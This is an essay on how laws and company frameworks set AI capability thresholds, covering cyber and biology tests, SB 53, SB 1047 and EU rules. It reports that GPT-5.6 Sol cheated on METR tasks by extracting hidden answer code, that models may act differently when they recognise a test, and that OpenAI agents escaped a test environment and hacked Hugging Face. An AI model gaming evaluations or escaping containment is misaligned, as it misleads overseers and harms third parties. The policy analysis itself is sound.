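AI companies already describe dangerous levels of ability in their safety policies, but mostly in words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only one of Anthropic's capability thresholds had a number. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried to turn these descriptions into thresholds that an outsider could check.

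The analysis starts from expected harm, which for each type of attack is the number of attempts a year, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success does. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1 percent succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected harm is $100 million. If a model doubles the success rate, the harm rises to $200 million, and if it also doubles the number of attempts, to $400 million.

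Anterola and colleagues measure the chance of success on a simulated corporate network, where a model has to carry out a 32-step attack. They propose stronger safeguards for any model that completes the whole attack at least once within a budget of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes. In tests published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, never did. The threshold would therefore have covered Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 but not Opus 4.6.

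This is nearly as clear as a speed limit, but the result depends on how many times the tester runs the test. A model with a one-in-twenty chance of completing the attack would fail all ten runs about 60 percent of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 runs. A law would have to specify the number of runs, the token budget and the tools the model may use. A developer that ran the test itself would also have little reason to help its model perform as well as it can.

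Deciding what should follow from a test result is harder. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to the most capable models would add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime losses. They compare this with the $1 billion of damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's SB 53, though that threshold applies to a single incident and most of their total comes from many small frauds. Their estimate depends on total cybercrime losses worldwide, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, so the added losses could range from roughly $14 billion to $136 billion. Even the low estimate is far above $1 billion. But if the developer gave the same model only to vetted customers, the losses would depend on how well the vetting worked, and for that Anterola and colleagues use their own guesses. A capability test can't settle this because it measures the model, not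 how the company releases it.

### Biology

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set a defensible threshold. An attacker has to succeed at every stage from planning to delivery, so the overall chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a novice has a 50 percent chance of making a workable plan and a 1 percent chance of completing the practical stages that follow, for an overall chance of 0.5 percent. A chatbot that guaranteed a workable plan would raise the overall chance only to 1 percent, while one that raised the practical chance from 1 to 10 percent would raise it to 5 percent.

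Most existing tests measure knowledge and planning. Leading models already score near the maximum on some of them, so those tests no longer distinguish between strong models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that such tests, and tests whose questions have leaked into training data, are an unreliable basis for regulation. A pass mark can also be too low. On a widely used virology test, experts average about 22 percent, while GPT-4o scored about 30 percent in 2024 and GPT-5.5 about 52 percent in 2026. A pass mark at expert level would have covered leading models for two years without showing that any of them could help someone make a weapon.

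Anthropic has measured more directly how much its models help people, by running trials in which participants work on a protocol with or without the model. It decided in advance that a doubling of scores would be the warning level. Claude Opus 4 raised scores 1.82 times and Claude Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97 times, while testers judged the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues note that the trials were small and had no published margins of error, so these differences may be noise. If a law set its threshold at 2, Opus 4.5 would fall below it by 0.03. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety for this reason. A threshold of 1.5 would have covered both Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, but whoever set it would have to justify that number.

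The choice of harm matters as much as the pass mark. SB 53 counts an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people as a catastrophe, while Anterola and colleagues sketch a threshold for biology that concerns mass-casualty attacks. They accept that it would miss some models that could help cause smaller attacks. For other harms, researchers haven't agreed on what to measure. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds that nobody can yet say precisely when an ability creates a realistic threat of people losing control of an AI system, partly because two moderate abilities may be dangerous in combination.

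### Unclear results

A randomised trial offers much better evidence than a written test, but it can still leave a regulator unsure. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use leading chatbots without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 had only the ordinary internet. Four people in the chatbot group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

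So few people succeeded that the comparison could not show much. The researchers therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned before the trial. It suggested that chatbot users were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and more than a doubling. The table shows how four possible legal thresholds would apply to these results.

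| A law covers the model if | Core tasks: 0.79 times as likely (0.24 to 2.62) | Combined estimate: 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) |
|---|---|---|
| The trial finds a statistically significant improvement | Not covered | Not covered |
| The best estimate shows any improvement | Not covered | Covered |
| The best estimate shows at least a doubling | Not covered | Not covered |
| The trial fails to rule out a doubling | Covered | Covered |

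The last row puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the EU does when a provider contests the presumption. Otherwise, a developer could avoid duties by running a weak trial. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula for a one-sided test, a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had.

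Such trials are also slow. The participants spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory between June and August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026, when Anthropic had already released newer models than any in the trial. The trial may also understate what a skilled attacker or a better model could do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because novices often failed to get the best from the chatbots, and 40 percent of the chatbot group never uploaded a photograph for analysis.

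Software tests are quicker but can be just as unclear. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It calculates this from more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

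GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a range from 5 to 40, if METR follows its normal practice and counts cheating as failure. If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, the horizon is 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, which is more than five years of full-time work. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is over 270 hours. A law covering models with a horizon of at least 24 hours would exclude GPT-5.6 Sol on the normal count and include it on the other two. If the law used the top of the range instead of the central estimate, it would include the model on the normal count as well.

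How a test should score cheating depends on the harm lawmakers want to prevent. If they want to know whether a model can do an engineer's job, a stolen answer shouldn't count. If they are worried about models breaking into computers, finding the hidden code is evidence of that skill. Counting cheating as failure also lowers the scores of models that cheat more, which could spare their developers some duties. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

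METR considered none of the three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. This was a sensible response to a bad measurement, but it replaced a number with expert judgment. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. A test written into law would need a tester whose conclusions the developer couldn't block.

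### Comparing a model with the leaders

A law can avoid choosing a fixed level of danger by comparing each model with the best ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, defines a frontier model this way. Brundage and colleagues present that definition alongside their own. The EU's test of high-impact capabilities is also relative but has no time limit.

| Definition | A model qualifies if | Who can apply it, and when | Cost |
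|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | It outperforms every model in wide use for at least 12 months, on ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities | The developer after training; outsiders once they have access | Low for ordinary benchmarks, much higher for high-risk tests |
| Brundage and colleagues | It is at most a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks | The same | Low once regulators agree on the benchmarks |
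| EU high-impact capabilities | It matches or exceeds the most advanced models | The Commission, using tests or the provider's forecasts | Higher, because each dispute needs its own file and reasons |

The two twelve-month definitions differ in small ways that could matter in a law. A model that equals the best one from a year ago qualifies under Brundage and colleagues' definition but not under the Forum's. The Forum's definition also depends on when a model came into wide use, so a strong model that a company offers to only a few customers would never raise the level that other models must exceed. Brundage and colleagues include whole systems as well as models, so an ordinary model could qualify because of the tools its developer built around it.

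A relative test tolerates poor measurement better than a fixed pass mark. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours, about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore within a year of the best models on any of METR's three estimates, and the argument over cheating wouldn't affect whether the law covers it.

The nine models compared earlier give a rough idea of how such a test would work. The best one at the end of July 2025 scored just under 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the best score had risen by 15 points in the previous year, the line would be at about 134. The law would then cover o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 and Grok 4 but not the other five, which would remove every apparent error of the two compute thresholds. This is partly circular, because those errors were judged by the same index, but it shows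 that general benchmarks can separate the leaders from the rest.

The line would be less stable if the pace of progress changed. If the best score had risen by only 8 points, the line would be at 141, Grok 3 would fall outside and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be almost exactly on it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown could leave very few systems in scope and a leap could bring in many. They suggest separate thresholds for particular risks to cover specialised models, which can be dangerous but score badly on general tests. Those thresholds would bring back the problem of choosing a pass mark for biology.

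Having to wait for a finished model is a limited problem for relative definitions, because a company trying to build one of the best models in the world knows that its model will probably qualify. A company aiming for the middle of the field can't be sure. Under a purely relative law, it might learn only after training that it should have protected the model from theft from the start.

### Compute first, then tests

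Combining the two measures solves that problem. If regulators used compute as a filter, as Heim and others propose, developers that crossed the threshold would at first have only duties that don't depend on what the finished model can do, such as notifying the regulator and securing the training run. Test results before release would then determine whether a developer had to do more, such as limiting who can use the model. The 2023 Executive Order came fairly close to this. It required developers above its threshold to report the results of safety tests, but it set no further duties for models that did badly.

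The number of tests looks manageable. Kumar and Manning forecast 32 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If testing each one took ten people six weeks, the year's work would need about 42 full-time testers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety testing of frontier AI, mostly at nonprofits and government institutes, so this would be demanding but feasible. Running a laboratory trial with 500 participants for every model, however, would take 16,000 people a year. Regulators would have to use quick tests on all the models, run trials only on an occasional leading one, and assume that other models of similar ability would have given a similar result.

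Much depends on how the law treats unclear results, which are what biology tests now give for most leading models. If the law treated those models as safe until someone proved otherwise, developers would benefit from bad tests. It would be better to apply the full duties unless the tests show that a model is clearly below the dangerous level, because developers would then have a reason to pay for larger trials. But for the leading models, this default would usually decide which duties apply, so the outcome would look much like the EU's presumption. The tests would mainly help developers of weaker models above the compute threshold. A company with a model like Llama 3.1-405B could show cheaply that the model is far behind the leaders and drop to light duties, without having to argue that its case is exceptional. Brundage and colleagues mention a similar idea, in which technically expert regulators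 can grant exemptions quickly.

Keeping the compute threshold also guards against poor tests. Heim observes that a developer can lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much weaker overall. With the compute threshold in place, a company that held its model back during testing would still have the early duties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that tests for known dangers shouldn't replace compute as the main trigger, because they can't detect failures nobody has thought of.

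That paper proposes using general tests to adjust the threshold instead. If a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier one, regulators could lower the threshold. These changes would be based on actual improvements in efficiency, whereas a fixed schedule would be based on guesses about them. Each reduction would still bring many weak models under the rules, but a regulator with enough staff could exempt most of them after a cheap test.

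Test results also go out of date. A developer can improve a model after release with more post-training or better tools, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A law could require a new test when a developer makes a large change, but it would need to define a large change, and compute is a poor measure of one, as the EU's one-third rule shows. The regulator could instead rerun the quick tests automatically every month on the version that customers use. This would catch improvements that the developer didn't report, but not improvements that users make with their own tools or by modifying an open model.

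## What happens when developers write their own thresholds?

Capability tests need thresholds, and the people who know most about a model usually work for the company that built it. California and the EU therefore let developers write their own thresholds and hold them to those thresholds by law. In Kaplow's terms such a threshold is a rule, but the company that must obey it also writes it, usually decides whether a model has crossed it, and can change it.

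### California's duty to publish and follow

SB 53 requires large frontier developers (those above both its compute and revenue thresholds) to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, responds when a model crosses one, uses outside assessors and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The law defines a catastrophe, but each company decides what level of capability could lead to one.

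A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company with these duties. The law also bans misleading statements about following the framework, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It has no such exemption for breaking the framework, so a company that honestly misread its promise could still be liable.

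A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this rule would let the company raise a threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday that would have crossed the old threshold, and publish the change four weeks later. The company would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it released the model, so outsiders might notice sooner. But no official has to approve the change, even if it weakens the framework.

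### Risk tiers in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets stricter requirements for the thresholds that companies write. Companies sign it voluntarily, as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the main systemic risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, each signatory must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company must also describe the safeguards that each tier requires.

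Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, with their assumptions. A single forecast proves little. If a company gives a 20 percent chance of reaching the next cyber tier within a year and reaches it in June, that could be chance. But if it made five independent forecasts of 20 percent and all five events happened, officials could reasonably conclude that the company underestimates its models, since the odds of that would be about one in 3,000 if the forecasts were accurate. A forecast also makes it more awkward for a company to move a threshold at the last minute, because the AI Office would have a dated record of when the company expected to cross it.

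Californians can read a developer's whole framework, apart from redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security, while in Europe the AI Office gets the full version and the public may get only a summary. The Code also regulates who judges risk inside a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership of the risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. This can prevent the manager who wants to release a model from being the only person who assesses it, though the other assessors may work for the same company.

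### How companies worded their thresholds

Companies mostly define their thresholds in words rather than numbers, so much depends on who interprets them. The table lists the main thresholds from two safety policies, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Threshold | Wording | Who judged | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI Safety Level 3 (2023) | Models that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" | Anthropic | Anthropic replaced the wording in 2024 |
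| Anthropic, weapons (2024) | Ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons of mass destruction | Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule it out for Claude Opus 4 and applied the safeguards |
| Anthropic, AI research (2024) | "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | The same two officers | Anthropic has not announced crossing it |
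| OpenAI, High cyber (2025) | A model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber (2025) | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help | The same | OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September 2026 |

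### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, before any law required one. It matched each level of danger with a set of safeguards. According to its announcement, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards. At the time, no Anthropic model was near the level where this was likely to matter.

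The first real test came in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but it applied the stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that the model didn't. That was a cautious reading of its own rule. About a week earlier, however, it had narrowed the security standard that went with those safeguards, without changing the threshold. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees who had access to the systems that process a model's weights. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the change, which Anthropic presented as minor.

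Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, rebuilt Anthropic's policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and dropped the pledge to stop development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

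The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, it may leave the field to less careful ones. This is a serious argument, but it was just as true in 2023, when the promise placed little burden on Anthropic. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic made the change, but it didn't prevent it, because a company that changes its policy only has to publish and justify the new version. The law may discourage strong promises, because a company can be fined for breaking a specific commitment but not for leaving it out. There is no evidence that Anthropic acted for this reason, and the reported motive was competition.

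### A twofold speed-up

Anthropic's threshold for AI research looks more precise because it is based on a number. The 2024 version concerned growth in effective training compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. A model would meet the threshold if it could help produce two years' worth of growth in one year, measured at the average rate from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic put that rate at about 35-fold a year, which compounds to roughly 1,000-fold over two years. Its more recent test, a sustained twofold speed-up of research, keeps the factor of two.

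Applying this test requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. Suppose coding takes half of a research team's time and a model makes it instant, so the team works twice as fast. If checking the model's code takes a tenth of the team's original working time, the team works only about 1.7 times as fast. Two honest assessors who disagree about how much checking is necessary could therefore disagree about whether the team has crossed the threshold.

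Asking staff doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold either. For the system card, or safety report, of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees, most of them heavy users of its coding tool. Half said their productivity had at least doubled. But a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for chips to run an experiment, so research may not progress twice as fast. Requiring the doubling to be "sustained" adds another judgment. One good month doesn't count, but Anthropic could only be sure it had crossed the threshold after research had been running at double speed for some time.

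### OpenAI and the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, its highest cyber threshold. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, it named Astra its first Critical model. Axios reported that OpenAI began a limited release two days later and restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

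Companies sometimes admit to crossing their own thresholds. OpenAI put its most important product in its most dangerous category, Critical, just before selling it. But the decision came after public scrutiny had increased sharply. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and in August *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules as a result. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI decided which safeguards were adequate while it was revising the framework.

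### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over whether a company had broken its own framework began a few weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cyber ability, although the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* acknowledged that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then claimed that OpenAI had released the model without the extra safeguards its framework required for such a model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. If the group was right, OpenAI had also broken state law.

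OpenAI denied this. It said that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had tried to clarify this in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found that the model lacked such autonomy. But OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

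Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had read the documents and didn't think they were ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. It added that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before a release.

However one reads the sentence, OpenAI treated uncertainty inconsistently. It was unsure whether the model had reached the High cyber level, so it applied cyber safeguards as a precaution. It was also unsure how to measure autonomy, but there it relied on its best estimate and left out the extra safeguards. A company can defend either approach, but its framework should state which one applies before the company knows which would be cheaper. OpenAI settled the meaning of its rule in the same document that announced the model, which in effect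 turned the rule into a standard that OpenAI applied to itself.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the complaint appears to have led to no finding, penalty or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex by December 2026. Nobody outside OpenAI therefore appears to have ruled on what the sentence meant.

### What the state did enforce

California did go to court over a different matter, the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. Yet the state brought its two claims under older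 laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million. A spokesperson told CBS News that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

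SB 53 seems to have been a poor fit for the attack, which Constantin reports triggered none of the law's disclosure rules. The law's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The duty to follow a framework is broader because a framework must cover internal use, but to enforce it the state would have to prove that OpenAI broke a particular promise. By contrast, the state can argue that a company's conduct was unfair without first settling what one sentence of a safety policy means.

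The company also holds most of the evidence. Bonta had served a subpoena around the beginning of October as part of what the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described as a wider inquiry into security incidents. His complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with his office. If the state needs months and a lawsuit to learn what happened in a widely reported attack, it is unlikely to notice a company quietly misapplying a threshold.

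### Expert knowledge and a reason to write loosely

Developers have advantages in writing thresholds because they see a model's abilities before anyone else and can revise a threshold in weeks, much faster than lawmakers can. Anthropic had a threshold for AI speeding up its own research in 2024, when lawmakers were still arguing about 10²⁶ FLOP. In the earlier inequality, letting companies write the rules shifts most of F, the cost of writing them, to the people who can do it most cheaply.

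A company that writes its own threshold bears all the cost of a strict one and only part of the harm from a loose one. Suppose extra safeguards would delay a model, costing the company $50 million. Without them, there is a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $100 million and the safeguards are worth having. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion, its own expected loss is only $10 million, less than the cost of the safeguards. Some managers clearly care about harm beyond what their company would pay for, but the law shouldn't depend on that.

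There is evidence for both sides, but it is stronger for the worry about revision. Companies have been fairly willing to say that a model may have crossed a threshold, but less reliable about sticking to the consequences they had set, as the narrowed security standard and the abandoned pause show. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

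Outside auditors would help judge developers' policies and practices. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors with access to confidential information check a company's practices against its own stated policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. Checking against best practices matters most, because a company can follow a weak policy perfectly. Illinois already requires audits, and the FRONTIER Act would also require them.

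Legislators could also bar companies from applying a weakened threshold to any model whose training began before they published the change. A developer could still correct a bad threshold for its next model, and a regulator could grant exceptions when the old one was plainly mistaken. The law could also require courts to interpret unclear promises against the company that wrote them, as courts commonly do with insurance policies. If OpenAI's wording was ambiguous, that rule would have required the extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Both changes would give companies another reason to promise less, so they would work only alongside minimum requirements like the EU Code's measurable tiers.

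## What would a duty of reasonable care require of frontier developers?

A developer that only has to follow its own safety framework can satisfy the law by promising little. A duty of reasonable care would hold it to a test it didn't write. Courts already apply this test in negligence law. To recover damages, an injured person generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable, that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have in the same position, and that this caused the harm.

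A duty of reasonable care would require developers to take reasonable precautions, not to prevent every accident. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, weighted by how likely that harm is. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on further testing and safeguards before releasing a model, and this would cut the chance of a $1 billion cyberattack from 3 percent to half a percent. Expected harm would fall by $25 million, from $30 million to $5 million, so under Hand's test a reasonable developer would do the work. If the work cost $40 million, the developer could leave it out. Courts rarely have figures like these, so they also look at what experts knew at the time and what others in the industry did.

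Negligence law already applies to AI companies. A statute can add to it by defining which harms count, requiring developers to keep evidence, and letting the state act before anyone is hurt. California's SB 1047 would have done all three.

### The wording of SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The developer also had to "take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures" to keep its models from posing unreasonable risks of "critical harm", a category of very serious harms that the bill defined. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause such harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards.

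A separate clause banned release "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm. The ban was stricter than the duty of reasonable care in one respect, because it depended on the remaining risk rather than on the developer's effort. A company could take every precaution that a careful developer would take and still have to withhold its model if it was too dangerous.

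The bill listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its protocol
- how faithfully it followed the protocol
- whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks

All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive", and none had an assigned weight. A good protocol therefore helped a developer in court but wasn't a safe harbour, meaning conduct that the law treats as enough to meet the duty.

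The main difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 is that SB 1047 would have held developers to a standard of reasonable care, not only to their own frameworks. Under SB 53, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what one sentence in OpenAI's framework meant. Under SB 1047, OpenAI could have won that argument and still lost the case if a reasonable developer would have added the missing safeguards anyway. A company that weakened its protocol would also have created evidence against itself.

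Comparing a developer with its peers could raise or lower the standard of care. If one company adopted a better way to prevent theft of its model, the others would look careless until they caught up. But if the leading companies all dropped a safeguard at about the same time, each could cite the others' conduct as evidence that it had acted reasonably.

The state attorney general could sue for damages, including punitive damages, and for a court order. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of compute, the maximum penalty would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

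### How the states replaced the duty

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting in part that it left out small specialised models. That objection concerned the bill's scope, not its duty of care. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, also leaves those models out, and it replaces the duty of care with a requirement to publish frameworks. The duty was probably harder to accept than his objection suggests, since critics had said SB 1047 would stifle innovation.

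New York made a similar change. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law relies instead on safety protocols and prompt incident reports. New York may have copied California, as legislatures often do.

Companies may also prefer clear duties to vague ones, even when the clear ones are less favourable. Baker and Raskolnikov explain in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that a company can adjust its precautions to a vague law at little cost, but it can't avoid the greater chance that a regulator will disapprove of what it does. CLS Blue Sky Blog's 2017 summary of the paper adds that uncertainty harms companies when regulators are more likely to pursue larger violations. OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the Illinois law, which requires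 outside audits, is consistent with this explanation, though the companies may have had other reasons.

### The Senate draft

The idea of a general duty returned in Congress in September 2026, when Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Commerce Committee chair) and Amy Klobuchar (the senior Democrat in the talks) were negotiating a bill on the most capable models. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

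*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products. The company would have to show its care to an official, possibly before any harm had occurred, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the injured person has to prove carelessness after the event. Rozen couldn't determine what would count as "reasonable", so the secretary and then judges would have to decide that central question.

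No text of the bill appears to be public. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. President Trump had already suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Cruz told reporters he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

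The proposals that do have a text vary widely. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft with a much wider duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that developers could be liable for financial loss, damaged reputations and psychological anguish as well as physical injury, and in some cases would be liable without proof of carelessness. Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) describes a House bill that is closer to SB 53, but under which the Commerce Department would write rules on what a company's published framework must contain. Those rules could make a company's promises stricter without a court defining reasonable care.

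### Exact harms and inexact risks

Lawmakers often try to make a broad duty more definite by putting a number on the harm. SB 1047's threshold was "mass casualties", which it didn't define, or at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses SB 53's figures for a catastrophe, which are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. According to CNA, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of harm on that scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

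The thresholds of fifty people and $1 billion are exact. But a regulator deciding whether to block a model has to judge a harm that hasn't happened, and the bill gives no figure for how likely that harm must be. In the table, two officials consider three invented models. One thinks a 1 percent chance of harm within a year is enough to block a model, and the other requires 20 percent.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
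|---|---|---|---|
| Possible damage | $20 billion | $2 billion | $800 million |
| Chance within a year | 0.5 percent | 5 percent | 30 percent |
| Expected damage | $100 million | $100 million | $240 million |
| Is the harm large enough? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Official who requires 1 percent | Doesn't block | Blocks | Doesn't block |
| Official who requires 20 percent | Doesn't block | Doesn't block | Doesn't block |

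The officials agree on how much damage each model could do and how likely it is, but they still disagree about Model B. Neither can block Model C because its potential harm is below $1 billion, even though its expected damage is by far the highest. The $1 billion minimum works like any other numeric threshold, with errors on both sides, while how likely the harm must be remains a matter of judgment.

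"Imminent" also raises the question of how soon the harm must be expected. If thieves stole a model and seemed likely to build a weapon with it over two years, the risk would be serious and foreseeable but perhaps not imminent. The FRONTIER Act has the same difficulty, because the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order against a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

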